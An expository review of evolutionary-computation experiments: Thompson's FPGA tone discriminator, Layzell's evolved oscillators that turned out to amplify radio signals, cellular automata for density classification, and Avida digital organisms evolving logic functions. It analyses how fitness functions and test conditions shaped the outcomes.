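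In *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA*, Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022) report that they replicated Thompson's experiment and evolved a tone discriminator on an iCE40. The task is therefore not specific to the chip Thompson used. Their setup could load more than 130 times as many circuits per second as earlier approaches.

### A faulty specification or a useful freedom

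A buyer normally expects a tone discriminator to work on any chip of the right type and in any ordinary room. By that standard, Thompson's score was an incomplete specification. It rewarded good performance on one patch of one chip over a 10 °C range, and the search found a circuit that performed well under those conditions.

Thompson regarded the dependence as an unsolved problem, but one worth solving, because he had deliberately left the physics unconstrained. Human designers cannot calculate every electrical interaction in a circuit, so they divide it into parts, restrict how the parts can affect one another, and build up from them. Evolution tests the real device, so it can use interactions that designers have to exclude. In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson and colleagues (1999) hypothesized that conventional methods never consider most of the possible circuits.

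Thompson claimed that his circuit used significantly less silicon than a human design would need, though he admitted that a clever enough designer might prove him wrong. He built no competing design, so the size of the saving is unknown. The evidence that the circuit used effects outside the usual digital model is stronger, because neither the simulation nor the copy made from separate chips could do the task.

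*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) also found that evolved FPGA circuits were sensitive to temperature and to the individual chip. It calls this a drawback for conventional uses but a possible advantage for adaptive computing, where a device might keep adjusting to its own hardware. *Evolution in Materio* describes a discriminator for 100 Hz and 5 kHz tones evolved in a physical material instead of a circuit of logic cells. Some attempts failed, but at least one succeeded, even though the score only counted how often the output was on the correct side of a threshold. Thompson's own threshold experiments had failed, so whether such a score can guide evolution may depend on the material as well as the formula.

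The missing requirements were a defect if the circuit was to be used as a product, and Thompson's multi-chip plan was an attempt to add them. Temperature would have been the harder requirement to meet, because a circuit without a clock takes its timing from components that change as they warm. To satisfy a stricter score, the circuit would have had to compensate for that change as well as tell the tones apart.

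## The oscillator experiments and the circuit that became a radio

Test probes cannot reach most of the inside of an FPGA, which made the tone discriminator hard to analyse. Paul Layzell built a board of switches and separate components on which he could measure evolved circuits more easily. He used it to evolve oscillators, circuits that generate their own regularly repeating signal. His score gave credit for any output, even noise, because the search would not start otherwise. Half the runs produced the oscillator he wanted. Some other high-scoring circuits did not oscillate steadily and seem to have amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory.

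### The evolvable motherboard

*The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes a triangular grid of about 1,500 electronic switches, connected to plug-in boards that carry the components. Layzell estimates that the switches allow about 10⁴²⁰ different circuits. A computer can set all the switches in less than a millisecond. In the simplest encoding, each bit of the genotype opens or closes one switch. The boards can hold transistors, amplifiers or whole integrated circuits, so an experimenter can compare different building blocks.

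The switches also affect the circuits they connect. A closed switch behaves like a resistor of about 50 ohms, with a little capacitance and inductance. In an early trial, Layzell started the search from a poor hand-made NOT gate, a circuit that should turn a high input into a low output and vice versa. Its score tripled in about 470 generations, although it still used the same single transistor. Most of the gain came from connecting the transistor to 0 volts through every spare path on the board. The gate needed a low resistance there, and resistors in parallel have a lower combined resistance than one alone.

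### Why a random network of transistors stays silent

For the oscillator experiment, Layzell plugged in ten bipolar transistors but no capacitors, and set a target of 25 kHz. A conventional oscillator takes its timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, and a lower frequency needs a larger capacitance or resistance. Large capacitors are difficult to build into a chip, so manufacturers usually add them externally at extra cost. The tone discriminator had already shown that a circuit could get its timing from unintended properties of the hardware.

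Bird and Layzell explain why transistors make this task hard in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution*. A loop of logic gates is likely to oscillate because each gate already amplifies strongly. A single transistor amplifies only when its voltages and currents are within a certain range, called its operating point. Outside that range it is fully on or fully off, and small changes die out. Several transistors may need suitable operating points at once, and the amplified signal must return to the input with the right timing to sustain the oscillation. A random setting of the switches will almost never meet all these conditions.

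Layzell's first experiments rewarded only the frequency and amplitude (the size of the voltage swing) of oscillation. Circuits that did not oscillate scored zero, and almost no random circuits oscillated, so the search faced the bootstrap problem. He then changed the score to reward the amplitude of any output, including noise, so the program could rank circuits that could not yet oscillate.

Amplitude is a reasonable proxy here because an oscillator needs amplification, and a circuit can turn its faint electrical noise into a large output only if at least one transistor is amplifying. A noise amplifier still lacks the feedback that would sustain a regular signal, but it meets one requirement for oscillation that random circuits rarely meet.

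### The two-part score

With *T* for the target frequency, the score from Bird and Layzell is

fitness = *a* + *k* × (*f*ₘᵢₙ / *f*ₘₐₓ) × (*T* − |*T* − *f*|), if *f* is above 60 Hz

fitness = *a*, if *f* is 60 Hz or below

The program took 20 samples, one every 100 microseconds. The terms *a* and *f* are the output's amplitude and frequency, each averaged over those samples, and *f*ₘᵢₙ and *f*ₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings. The ratio *f*ₘᵢₙ/*f*ₘₐₓ is 1 for a perfectly steady frequency and falls towards 0 as the readings spread out. The last bracket measures closeness to the 25 kHz target. It equals *f* up to 25 kHz and then falls to zero at 50 kHz.

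The constant *k* comes from a frequency-to-voltage converter, which outputs a steady voltage proportional to the frequency of its input. Layzell set the converter so that 25 kHz gave 3 volts, the middle of its range, which makes *k* 0.00012 volts per hertz. The second part of the score is therefore worth 3 volts at the target frequency and only about 7 millivolts just above 60 Hz. The 60 Hz limit was meant to exclude hum from the mains supply, which alternates at 50 Hz in Britain.

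The converter also needs a signal of more than 10 millivolts. A circuit with a weaker output can presumably score only on amplitude, so at the start of a run the program selected mostly for amplitude. Once this had raised outputs above 10 millivolts, the frequency part of the score could also affect selection.

The table compares four kinds of circuit. In it, *r* is the ratio *f*ₘᵢₙ / *f*ₘₐₓ and *c* is the closeness bracket. The values are illustrative, although the amplitudes in the last two rows agree with those Bird and Layzell report. The sums assume that *a* is in volts, like the frequency term.

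| Circuit | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | About 0 | 0 |
| Noise amplifier, frequency reading at or below 60 Hz | *a* | 0.20 for 0.20 volts of noise |
| Noise amplifier, erratic reading above 60 Hz | *a* + *krc*, with *r* small | 0.32 for 0.20 volts, 10 kHz on average, *r* = 0.1 |
| Relay of an outside signal | *a* + *krc*, with *r* near 1 | 2.82 for 0.03 volts, 24.5 kHz, *r* = 0.95 |
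| Steady oscillator on target | *a* + *kT* | 3.10 for 0.10 volts, 25 kHz |

A circuit that relays an outside signal gets the same score as an oscillator if their outputs have the same amplitude, frequency and steadiness, because no term in the fitness function depends on where the signal comes from. A designer might think it unnecessary to state that an oscillator must generate its own signal. The test supplied no input, but the laboratory contained plenty of stray signals.

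The test was also short. Twenty samples at 100-microsecond intervals cover 2 milliseconds, or 50 periods of a 25 kHz wave. Including the time to set the switches and a 5-millisecond wait for the instruments to settle, a test took about 8 milliseconds, compared with five seconds for the tone discriminator. This speed lets a search try many more circuits, but a signal had to stay steady for only 2 milliseconds to earn full credit for steadiness.

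### Ten oscillators and some radios

Layzell used a genetic algorithm with rank selection and elitism. Of 20 runs, 10 produced a circuit that oscillated within 1 per cent of the target frequency, with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell call these the first oscillators evolved on physical hardware that reached their target frequencies.

Bird and Layzell could not work out how these circuits kept time. One possibility was a beat, the slow variation produced when two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency combine. Thompson had earlier evolved a simulated 4 kHz oscillator that Layzell describes as working this way, but Layzell found no sign of a beat when he probed a typical circuit from the new experiment. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance expected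 in the board did not oscillate at all. Bird and Layzell suspected that the switches played an important part. They could probe each switch's connections on the board, but not the circuitry inside the switch chips.

Other circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their outputs were only about 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. According to Bird and Layzell, some had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, and these signals stayed stable enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

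To pick up radio signals, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws very little current, because a small aerial supplies only a tiny current. The copper tracks on the motherboard's printed circuit board served as the aerial. They led to an open switch with an impedance (opposition to current) of at least 100 million ohms. This switch gave the circuits the sensitive input they needed, although an open switch would normally count as no connection.

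A simple test confirmed the high impedance. When someone brought a hand close to one of the non-oscillating circuits, its steady output voltage rose and stayed high while the hand was there. If the person touched earth, the voltage fell. Many of the circuits behaved this way. The test shows that they responded to nearby electric fields, but it doesn't identify the computers as the source of the fluctuating signals, and the paper describes no trial with the computers switched off.

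A second account, *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, originally read as though the researchers had made the aerial themselves, because an editor had introduced "We achieved this" into the sentence about the aerial and the high-impedance input. The journal, *Leonardo*, later printed a correction to "The circuits achieved this".

Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) brought the story to general readers and said the circuit had cheated. It describes one circuit, but the original paper refers to more than one. Layzell told the magazine he had reacted with "a mixture of respect and humor", as one might when a child solves a common problem in an original way.

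Bird and Layzell were mainly interested in the radio as a new kind of sensor. In a simulation, the programmer decides in advance which outside influences can reach a circuit and what effect they have. In this experiment, nobody had specified radio waves as an input. Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had acquired a sensor in a similar way, built by the British cybernetician Gordon Pask and demonstrated in 1958. Pask passed current through a solution of ferrous sulphate, in which threads of iron grew between electrodes. He rewarded useful behaviour with more current, which allowed more growth, but did not specify what should grow. He trained one such system in about half a day to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone.

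### Did the amplitude reward cause the radio?

Bird and Layzell link the radio to a score that rewarded amplifiers even when they amplified only noise. This explains how circuits that could pick up a radio signal survived and multiplied, but it doesn't fully explain their high scores. A radio circuit with an output of 10 to 50 millivolts earned at most 0.05 volts for amplitude, while a steady signal at the target frequency was worth 3 volts. On amplitude alone, a noise amplifier with a larger output would have beaten it. Most of a radio circuit's high score must have come from the frequency part, which was meant to describe a working oscillator.

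A radio might therefore have satisfied Layzell's original score as well. If the same instruments were used, they would have registered a relayed 25 kHz signal as an oscillation. But that score did not reward progress towards amplification, so the search was unlikely to reach either a radio or an oscillator. The amplitude reward made both reachable. The frequency part did not distinguish between them, the test was too short to reveal the radio's unsteadiness, and the computers supplied a signal to relay.

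The amplitude reward seems to have been what Doncieux and Mouret call a process helper, because an oscillator could still earn the best score. An oscillator on target with an output of 0.1 volts earns a score of 3.1. A noise amplifier that got no credit for frequency would need an amplitude of 3.1 volts to match it. Layzell ran his NOT gates from a 2.8-volt supply, and if the oscillators used a similar one, no noise amplifier could have reached that amplitude. The amplitude term still favors higher output among successful circuits, but that preference is fairly harmless.

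A radio could nonetheless prevent an oscillator from evolving. Suppose the population already contains the relay from the table, which scores 2.82, and a mutation produces a true oscillator with a steady frequency of 18 kHz and an amplitude of 0.3 volts. The oscillator scores 0.3 + 2.16 = 2.46 and ranks below the relay. Further mutations might tune it to 25 kHz, but under rank selection it starts with fewer offspring than the relay and may disappear before they do. If the oscillator appears first, selection can improve its frequency step by step, so the outcome may depend on which kind of circuit appears first.

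Chance of this kind would fit the mixed results, since ten of the twenty runs using the same score succeeded. Bird and Layzell do not say how many of the other ten produced radios, and some may have found nothing useful.

Dropping the amplitude reward halfway through the run would have helped little, because a radio would have lost at most 0.05 volts and kept its credit for frequency. A longer test would have addressed the problem more directly. If the radio signal drifted during a 200-millisecond test, *f*ₘᵢₙ and *f*ₘₐₓ would move apart and the score would fall. That test would still be about 25 times shorter than Thompson's. But it might also have penalised early oscillators that were not yet steady, and a sufficiently stable outside signal would still pass. Shielding the board, or changing the signals around it between tests, would have reduced the reward for relaying without making the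 test harder for a circuit that generated its own signal.

### The oscilloscope and the soldering iron

Layzell had already evolved a NOT gate that depended on a piece of laboratory equipment. It evolved from a random population with two transistors available. To score each circuit, the program applied 50 high and 50 low inputs in random order, added up the output voltages for the low inputs and subtracted those for the high ones. A circuit with a constant output scored about zero, halfway between the worst and best possible scores.

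At first about half the switches were closed, which joined nearly all the wires together and short-circuited the transistors. A little of the input leaked through to the output, so the output rose with the input, the opposite of what a NOT gate should do. This gave the circuits a slightly negative score, which Layzell had not expected. Selection therefore favoured circuits with fewer closed switches, whose transistors were more likely to be useful. For about 2,000 generations the best circuits did no better than that, apart from a few with lucky scores that they could not repeat. Around generation 2030 one circuit consistently scored just above zero, and some 50 generations later the population contained a nearly perfect gate.

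The finished gate had no connection to the 0-volt supply line, which it should have needed. Layzell found that current was reaching 0 volts through the oscilloscope he used to watch the output. When he unplugged it, the circuit stopped working. The oscilloscope had an impedance of 10 million ohms, high enough that an engineer would usually expect it to have almost no effect on a circuit. It played no part in calculating the score, but it stayed connected during the tests, so selection could favour a circuit that used it. A later NOT gate, which evolved with ten transistors and a different encoding, worked without the oscilloscope.

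Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Bird and Layzell had used good laboratory power supplies and extensive filtering, but tiny disturbances in the supply voltage apparently still reached the circuits. After the computer reloaded these circuits onto the motherboard, however, they oscillated whether the iron was on or off.

The circuit did need the computer to set the switches in the original order, and the same connections made in a different order failed to oscillate. Bird and Layzell suggest that the original sequence left some starting condition that the circuit needed, perhaps an electric charge. This would also explain the effect of the soldering iron, if the disturbance took the circuit out of a state that only the loading sequence could restore. The loading order never varied during evolution, so a circuit could come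 to depend on it, as Langeheine's logic gates had with the order of the test voltages.

### Aliasing in the Bell Labs oscillators

At Bell Labs, Lorenz Huelsbergen, Edward Rietman and Robert Slous also evolved oscillators, on an FPGA. They report in *Evolving oscillators in silico* that their circuits closely approximated the target frequencies, but by aliasing a harmonic, which is a whole-number multiple of a frequency. Aliasing is an error that makes a fast signal look like a slower one when an instrument samples it too slowly.

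Suppose the target is 1 kHz and the instrument takes 4,000 samples a second. Between samples, a 1 kHz wave completes a quarter of a cycle and a 5 kHz wave completes one and a quarter, which brings it to the same point in its cycle. The samples from the two waves are identical, so a score based on them gives a 5 kHz oscillator full marks for producing 1 kHz. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the Bell Labs experiment.

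Unlike the radio, the fast circuit in this example generates its own oscillation, but at the wrong frequency. It may also be easier to find. Logic cells switch in nanoseconds, so a loop of them tends to run fast. An evaluator that accepts several high frequencies as well as the intended one also gives the search more ways to pass.

The shape of the waveform was also free to vary. *Evolution in Materio*, which Rietman co-wrote, describes the output of one evolved oscillator from this work as a saw-tooth wave between about 1.5 and 3.8 volts, with random spikes above 5 volts, where an engineer would expect a square wave. It gives 1.5 volts as the highest level that the chip's logic counts as low and 3.8 volts as the lowest that it counts as high, so the output swung just far enough to register as pulses. The score depended on those pulses and did not reward clean digital levels. *Evolving oscillators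 in silico* reports that running the chip's transistors below their specified voltage, another departure from normal practice, often increased the number and quality of the solutions.

Layzell's instruments prevented aliasing. His computer took only 10,000 samples a second, so if it had sampled the output directly, a 25 kHz wave would have looked the same as a 5 kHz one. Instead, the frequency-to-voltage converter turned the output's frequency into a slowly changing voltage, which the computer could sample correctly. This is presumably why, three years after the Bell Labs results, Bird and Layzell could claim the first evolved oscillators to reach their targets.

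The converter could measure how fast the output was changing but not what was driving it, so a radio signal at the right frequency gave a correct reading. Detecting the radios required another kind of observation, and Layzell found them by viewing the outputs on an oscilloscope for longer than 2 milliseconds.

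## Cellular automata for majority voting: early gains that block better rules

A cellular automaton is a simulated array of identical cells that all update together, each according to the states of a few neighbours. Unlike the evolved circuits, it does not depend on instruments, temperature or stray signals. In the early 1990s, researchers at the Santa Fe Institute evolved cellular automata for a voting task. Most runs found a crude rule early, refined it and then stopped improving. Because no hardware was involved, the researchers looked for the cause in the score, the test patterns and the search itself.

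### Why local cells find voting hard

Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber (1994), in *Evolving Cellular Automata to Perform Computations*, mostly used a ring of 149 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, a table shared by all the cells determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of the three neighbours on either side. These seven cells can form 128 patterns, so a string of 128 output bits describes a complete rule.

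The density classification task is to turn every cell on the ring to 1 if most cells started as 1, and to 0 otherwise. The number of cells is odd, so there are no ties. The task is trivial for a program that can count all the cells, but each cell on the ring has no counter and sees only three cells in each direction, while the 1s that determine the majority may be on the far side.

The obvious rule is for each cell to adopt the majority state among the seven it reads. In *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das tested this rule on 10,000 random starting patterns, and it scored zero. The cells quickly form solid blocks of 1s and 0s. Where two blocks meet, the cells on each side of the border are in their local majority, so neither block grows.

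No two-state rule that reads a fixed number of neighbours can classify every pattern on rings of every size, but this limit depends on the required form of the answer. Crutchfield and colleagues describe a variant in which the final pattern may alternate between 0 and 1, with blocks of repeated 1s or 0s showing which state had the majority. A rule that reads only three cells solves this variant perfectly.

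For comparison, Mitchell and her co-authors used a hand-designed rule named GKL after its inventors, Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin. A cell in state 0 takes the majority state among itself, its left neighbour and the cell three places to its left. A cell in state 1 does the same using the cells one and three places to its right. The inventors wanted to store a single bit reliably in a noisy system, but the rule also classifies density well, making errors only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal.

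### Easy patterns as an early signal

*Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das, 1996) describes the main experiment. Each run evolved a population of 100 rules for 100 generations. In each generation the program drew 100 new starting patterns, half with a majority of 1s, and ran every rule on them for up to about 300 steps. A rule's score was the fraction of patterns it classified correctly. The 20 best rules survived unchanged, and crossover between them produced the other 80, each with two mutated bits.

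A rule earned no credit for a final pattern that was only mostly correct. In an earlier version of the experiment, described in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, Packard scored rules by the fraction of cells that ended in the correct state. Mitchell and colleagues tried both scores and got qualitatively similar results.

The choice of starting patterns had a larger effect. If a coin toss sets each of the 149 cells, the number of 1s is usually close to half, and about 95 per cent of these unbiased patterns contain between 63 and 86 1s. They are the hardest cases, and runs that scored rules on them very rarely found good ones. The main experiment therefore spread its patterns evenly over all densities, from almost no 1s to almost all 1s, so only about 16 per cent had between 63 and 86 1s.

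Suppose a rule answers 0 unless more than 90 per cent of the cells start as 1s. If the proportion of 1s is spread evenly across the test patterns, the rule is right on the half with a 0 majority and on about another tenth of all patterns, so it scores 0.6. A rule that always answers 0 scores 0.5. On unbiased patterns both rules score 0.5, because patterns with more than 90 per cent 1s practically never occur. The easy patterns therefore let the search reward an early improvement without changing which answers counted as correct.

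### From constant answers to expanding blocks

Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber divide a typical run into four epochs, each of which begins when the program finds a better kind of rule.

In the first, the leaders always turn the ring to 0s or always turn it to 1s. These default rules are right on exactly half the patterns. They resemble the constant-voltage circuit that led Thompson's first generation, but they do perform better than most random rules, which classify almost nothing correctly. The initial population always contained some default rules because the program had spread the proportion of 1s evenly across the rule tables, and a table whose outputs are nearly all 0 tends to fill the ring with 0s.

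In the second epoch, rules appear that still have a default answer but also correctly classify some extreme patterns of the opposite kind. A rule that normally gives 0 might now give 1 when nearly every cell starts as a 1.

In the third epoch, block-expanding rules appear. One kind turns the ring to 0s unless the starting pattern contains a long enough run of 1s, often about seven, which it then spreads around the ring. The opposite kind expands runs of 0s. In the fourth epoch, these rules stop improving, and their training scores stay at around 0.9.

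A long run of 1s is evidence that 1s are in the majority, but weak evidence when the vote is close. A random arrangement of 149 cells contains seven adjacent 1s about 56 per cent of the time if 80 of the cells are 1s, and about 28 per cent of the time if 69 are. A rule that chose 1s whenever it found such a run, and 0s otherwise, would be right on 56 per cent of the first group and 72 per cent of the second, an average of 64 per cent. This rough estimate agrees with the 0.643 that Crutchfield and colleagues measured for an evolved rule of this kind on unbiased patterns.

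It also explains why block-expanding rules fail on larger rings, which have more places for a run to occur. In evenly balanced patterns, the chance of seven adjacent 1s is about 42 per cent on 149 cells, 90 per cent on 599 and 98 per cent on 999, so on the largest ring the rule outputs 1 nearly every time. The score did not penalise this because every test during evolution used 149 cells.

### Rules that compare distant blocks

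In 300 runs, Crutchfield and colleagues got default rules 11 times, block-expanding rules 280 times and "particle" rules 9 times. They call the last kind "particle" rules because moving boundaries carry information across the ring. The table shows how one example of each kind scored on unbiased patterns.

| Kind of rule | Runs out of 300 | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
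| Default | 11 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Block-expanding | 280 | 0.643 | 0.513 | 0.502 |
| Boundary-signalling (particle) | 9 | 0.775 | 0.740 | 0.728 |

A boundary-signalling rule also begins by sorting the cells into local blocks, but it can then determine which of two neighbouring blocks is larger. A border with 1s on its left and 0s on its right stays still. At a border with 0s on its left and 1s on its right, a checkerboard of alternating 0s and 1s appears and grows in both directions.

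*Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms* lists the speeds of these boundaries for one evolved rule. Suppose a ring running this rule contains one block of 60 0s and one block of 89 1s. The checkerboard advances into each block at one cell per step. After 60 steps, it has replaced all the 0s and reaches the stationary border. The collision creates a new edge, where 1s advance into the checkerboard at three cells per step. The far edge of the checkerboard is still moving away at one cell per step, so the 1s reach it after another 60 steps and fill the ring.

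The smaller block loses because the checkerboard crosses it first, and no cell counts anything. Exactly half the checkerboard's cells are 1s, so it favours neither side and can persist until a collision determines which block wins. A random starting pattern produces many such contests, first between small neighbouring blocks and later between larger ones. This is close to how the GKL rule works, although the search started from random tables.

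### Specialists for one half of the task

In density classification, swapping the 0s and 1s in the starting pattern should reverse the answer. Default rules break this symmetry because they give the same answer to both versions. The score does not penalize this, since a rule that is right on every 0-majority pattern and no others gets 0.5, the same as a rule that is right on half of each group.

About half the runs produced specialists in patterns with few 1s, and the rest produced specialists in patterns with many. The two kinds almost never coexisted for long in one population. Rules that recognised extreme patterns, and later the block-expanding rules, elaborated on whichever default had taken over. Mitchell and her co-authors concluded that breaking the symmetry raises fitness in the short term but "ultimately prevents the discovery of the most highly fit strategies".

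They also gave a theoretical reason why an asymmetric rule table hurts performance. If most of a table's 128 outputs are 0, the rule will reduce the number of 1s in some patterns where 1s have a narrow majority. This can leave 1s in the minority and lead to the wrong answer. A rule that does the task well should therefore have about as many 1s as 0s in its table. The GKL table has exactly as many 1s as 0s, while the evolved block-expanding rules tended to have more of one than the other.

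One remedy would be to score each rule on the worse of its two halves, but this could bring back the bootstrap problem, as could scoring a circuit by its worst chip. Another is to build the symmetry into the encoding, so that each entry in the table fixes the output for the opposite pattern. This would cut the string from 128 bits to 64, but it would exclude the GKL rule, which treats 0s and 1s as opposites only if left and right are exchanged as well. An encoding that exchanges both 0s with 1s and left with right would keep the GKL rule.

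In 1994 the group had not yet tried a symmetric encoding, and it warned that such an encoding might make innovation harder. It therefore based its diagnosis on close observation of many runs, without directly comparing searches that could and could not break the symmetry.

### When the tests become too easy

The even spread of patterns also meant that once a population consisted of block-expanding rules, most of the 100 test patterns no longer helped to rank them. Every rule that defaults to 0 gets nearly all the 0-majority patterns right, along with those that have a large majority of 1s. The ranking depends on the remaining patterns, which random sampling affects heavily. A rule that is right 90 per cent of the time will typically score between 0.87 and 0.93 on 100 patterns. Testing all the rules in a generation on the same sample removes only some of this luck.

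To test how much this mattered, the group started the search near a good solution, with an initial population of rules that each differed from GKL by a single bit. The program still did not recover GKL and keep it, because 100 patterns were too few to distinguish it reliably from its slightly worse neighbours. A larger sample would have helped, but it would have taken considerably more computing time.

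Harder patterns would also separate good rules from better ones, but the first population cannot use them, as we saw in the runs scored on unbiased patterns. So the tests need to become harder as the rules improve. Coevolution does this by keeping a second population of starting patterns and rewarding each pattern when rules fail on it.

Coevolving the rules with the test patterns made the results worse when used on its own. Werfel, Mitchell and Crutchfield, in *Resource Sharing and Coevolution in Evolving Cellular Automata*, cite an experiment by Paredis in which the two populations cycled. Each did well against the other in turn, but both did poorly against outside opponents. Default rules, which give the same answer for every pattern, show how such a cycle could arise without either population getting better at the task. If most rules always answer 1, patterns with a majority of 0s defeat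 them and multiply. Rules that always answer 0 then score well and take over, until patterns with a majority of 1s defeat them.

Juillé and Pollack combined coevolution with resource sharing, which gives a rule more credit for classifying a pattern that few other rules can. In the simplest version, each pattern has one point, split equally among the rules that classify it correctly. The only rule to solve a pattern earns the whole point, while 100 rules that solve the same pattern earn a hundredth each. When most rules specialize in one kind of pattern, solving the other kind is therefore worth more. The method still rewards correct answers, unlike searches that ignore the objective.

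Werfel and colleagues repeated this combination and tried to separate the effects of its two parts. They ran each method 50 times with 200 rules and 1,000 generations. The table shows the percentage of runs in which some rule reached a given score on unbiased patterns.

| Method | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 100 | 29 | 18 | 6 |
| Resource sharing | 100 | 43 | 37 | 10 |
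| Resource sharing and coevolution | 100 | 47 | 45 | 27 |

They concluded that resource sharing caused most of the improvement. The figures for 0.75 support this, since resource sharing doubled the success rate and coevolution added little. But at 0.80, most of the gain came only when the tests evolved too. With 50 runs per method, several of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The claim that coevolution fails on its own also relies on earlier work that used a somewhat different version of coevolution.

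In typical runs, resource sharing also kept the population diverse, as intended. Without it, the average difference between two rules fell from about 18 bits to 12 over nearly 800 generations. With resource sharing alone, the difference stayed at around 17.5 bits, and with both resource sharing and coevolution, it rose from about 15 to 21.

The first row of the table also suggests that many of the original runs may have stopped too soon. About 3 per cent of populations reached 0.70 in the 300 earlier runs, compared with 29 per cent when the same basic method used twice the population and ten times as many generations. All of these longer runs reached 0.65, after 14 generations on average, but most never reached 0.70, and those that did took an average of 397 generations. Early specialisation delayed better rules, sometimes beyond the end of the run, but did not always prevent them.

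### The best evolved rules

Other searches have found rules that score well above the particle rule's 0.775 in the first table. *Gene Expression Programming*, which introduces a different way of encoding evolved programs, reports two rules that score about 0.825, higher than any earlier hand-written rule. Juillé and Pollack's combined method reached about 0.86. In 2007, *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* still credited coevolution with the best results in its review of earlier work.

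Crutchfield and colleagues thought that about 0.85 was close to the limit for rules that read seven cells on a ring of 149. They based this estimate on the best rules then known and did not prove it.

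## Digital organisms rewarded for simple logic

The experiments with circuits and cellular automata showed that a search can stall without an early signal, but not which early rewards it needs, because nobody withdrew the rewards one at a time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), at Michigan State University and Caltech, did this in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves and compete for space. They rewarded the programs for nine logic functions, then repeated the experiment with some of the rewards missing.

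### How Avida turns logic into offspring

The programs run in Avida, a software platform that Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. Each organism has a genome, a circular list of instructions that runs on a simulated processor. The organism copies this list one instruction at a time, with occasional random errors. Its offspring goes into a nearby cell of a grid that holds 3,600 organisms and replaces any organism already there.

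In Avida, an organism's fitness is the rate at which it reproduces, which depends partly on how much processing time it gets. Experimenters can reward a behaviour by giving more time to the organisms that perform it. If two organisms are otherwise equal and one runs twice as fast, the faster one leaves about twice as many offspring. The size of a reward therefore matters in Avida, unlike in rank selection, which sorts organisms by score and chooses parents by their position in that order.

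In the 2003 experiment, an organism could read strings of 32 bits, combine them and output a new string. If the output was correct for one of the nine functions, the organism's speed rose by a fixed factor. An output with 31 correct bits did not raise its speed, and neither did performing the same function again. The table shows each function's output for the inputs X = 0011 and Y = 0101, which together cover all four combinations of two bits.

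| Function | Output | Fewest NAND operations | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT (not X) | 1100 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND (not both) | 1110 | 1 | 2 |
| AND (both) | 0001 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N (X or not Y) | 1011 | 2 | 4 |
| OR (either or both) | 0111 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N (X and not Y) | 0010 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR (neither) | 1000 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR (exactly one) | 0110 | 4 | 16 |
| EQU (both the same) | 1001 | 5 | 32 |

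The factors multiply, so the eight simpler functions together make an organism 2²⁰, or about a million, times faster, while EQU alone makes it 32 times faster. Lenski and colleagues studied EQU because it was the hardest of the nine, but an organism could do very well without it.

In Doncieux and Mouret's terms, the simpler rewards were more than a process helper because they changed the best solution. An organism gains nothing by performing the other eight functions when only EQU earns a reward, but the best organism performs all nine when all nine earn one. The theory of shaping rewards is meant to prevent such a change.

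### Why EQU takes five steps

Only one of Avida's 26 instructions, called nand, performs a logic operation. It outputs 0 where both inputs are 1, and 1 everywhere else. Every other function has to combine nand instructions with others that read, move and output the strings. The *Supplementary Information* (2003) to the paper includes a hand-written program for EQU, which uses nand five times:

| Step | Operation | Result | Function |
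|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X nand Y | 1110 | NAND |
| 2 | Y nand result 1 | 1011 | OR_N |
| 3 | X nand result 1 | 1101 | OR_N, with X and Y exchanged |
| 4 | Result 2 nand result 3 | 0110 | XOR |
| 5 | Result 4 nand itself | 1001 | EQU |

The first four operations produce XOR, which is 1 where the inputs differ. The fifth reverses every bit to produce EQU, which is 1 where the inputs agree. An exhaustive search showed that no combination of fewer than five nand operations produces EQU.

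Every intermediate result in this program is also the output of a rewarded function. An organism that had reached step 2 could output that result and quadruple its speed. The full program has 19 instructions, the fewest known that can compute EQU, and it cannot copy itself.

### With and without the simpler rewards

Each population started with 3,600 copies of an organism that could reproduce but could not perform any logic function. Its genome had 15 instructions for copying itself and 35 that did nothing. No single mutation could give it even the simplest function, so at first none of the logic rewards could affect selection. The populations had to drift until one organism had a few suitable mutations.

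When all nine functions were rewarded, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU within about 16,000 generations, but none of 50 did when only EQU was rewarded. The populations rewarded only for EQU tested more genotypes, 21.5 million each on average compared with 12.2 million. Organisms with no other functions to perform tended to have smaller genomes and reproduce faster.

The simpler rewards clearly made a large difference, but this does not prove that EQU can never evolve without them. If 5 per cent of populations without those rewards would succeed, the chance of 50 failures in a row would still be about 8 per cent.

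Nelson and Sanford (2011), in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, later ran 20 populations with no logic rewards. XOR and EQU never appeared. The other seven functions still arose by mutation in most of the runs, but none spread to more than 4 per cent of a population. These functions needed a reward to become common enough for later mutations to build on them.

### Which rewards the search could do without

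Lenski and colleagues then withdrew the reward for each of the eight simpler functions in turn, and for each of the 28 possible pairs. They ran ten populations under each of these 36 sets of rewards. EQU evolved at least once under every set, and in 124 of the 360 populations.

So the search needed some intermediate rewards, but no particular one or pair. The parents of the first EQU organisms also support this conclusion. They could perform between four and eight of the simpler functions, and each function was missing from at least one of the 23 parents.

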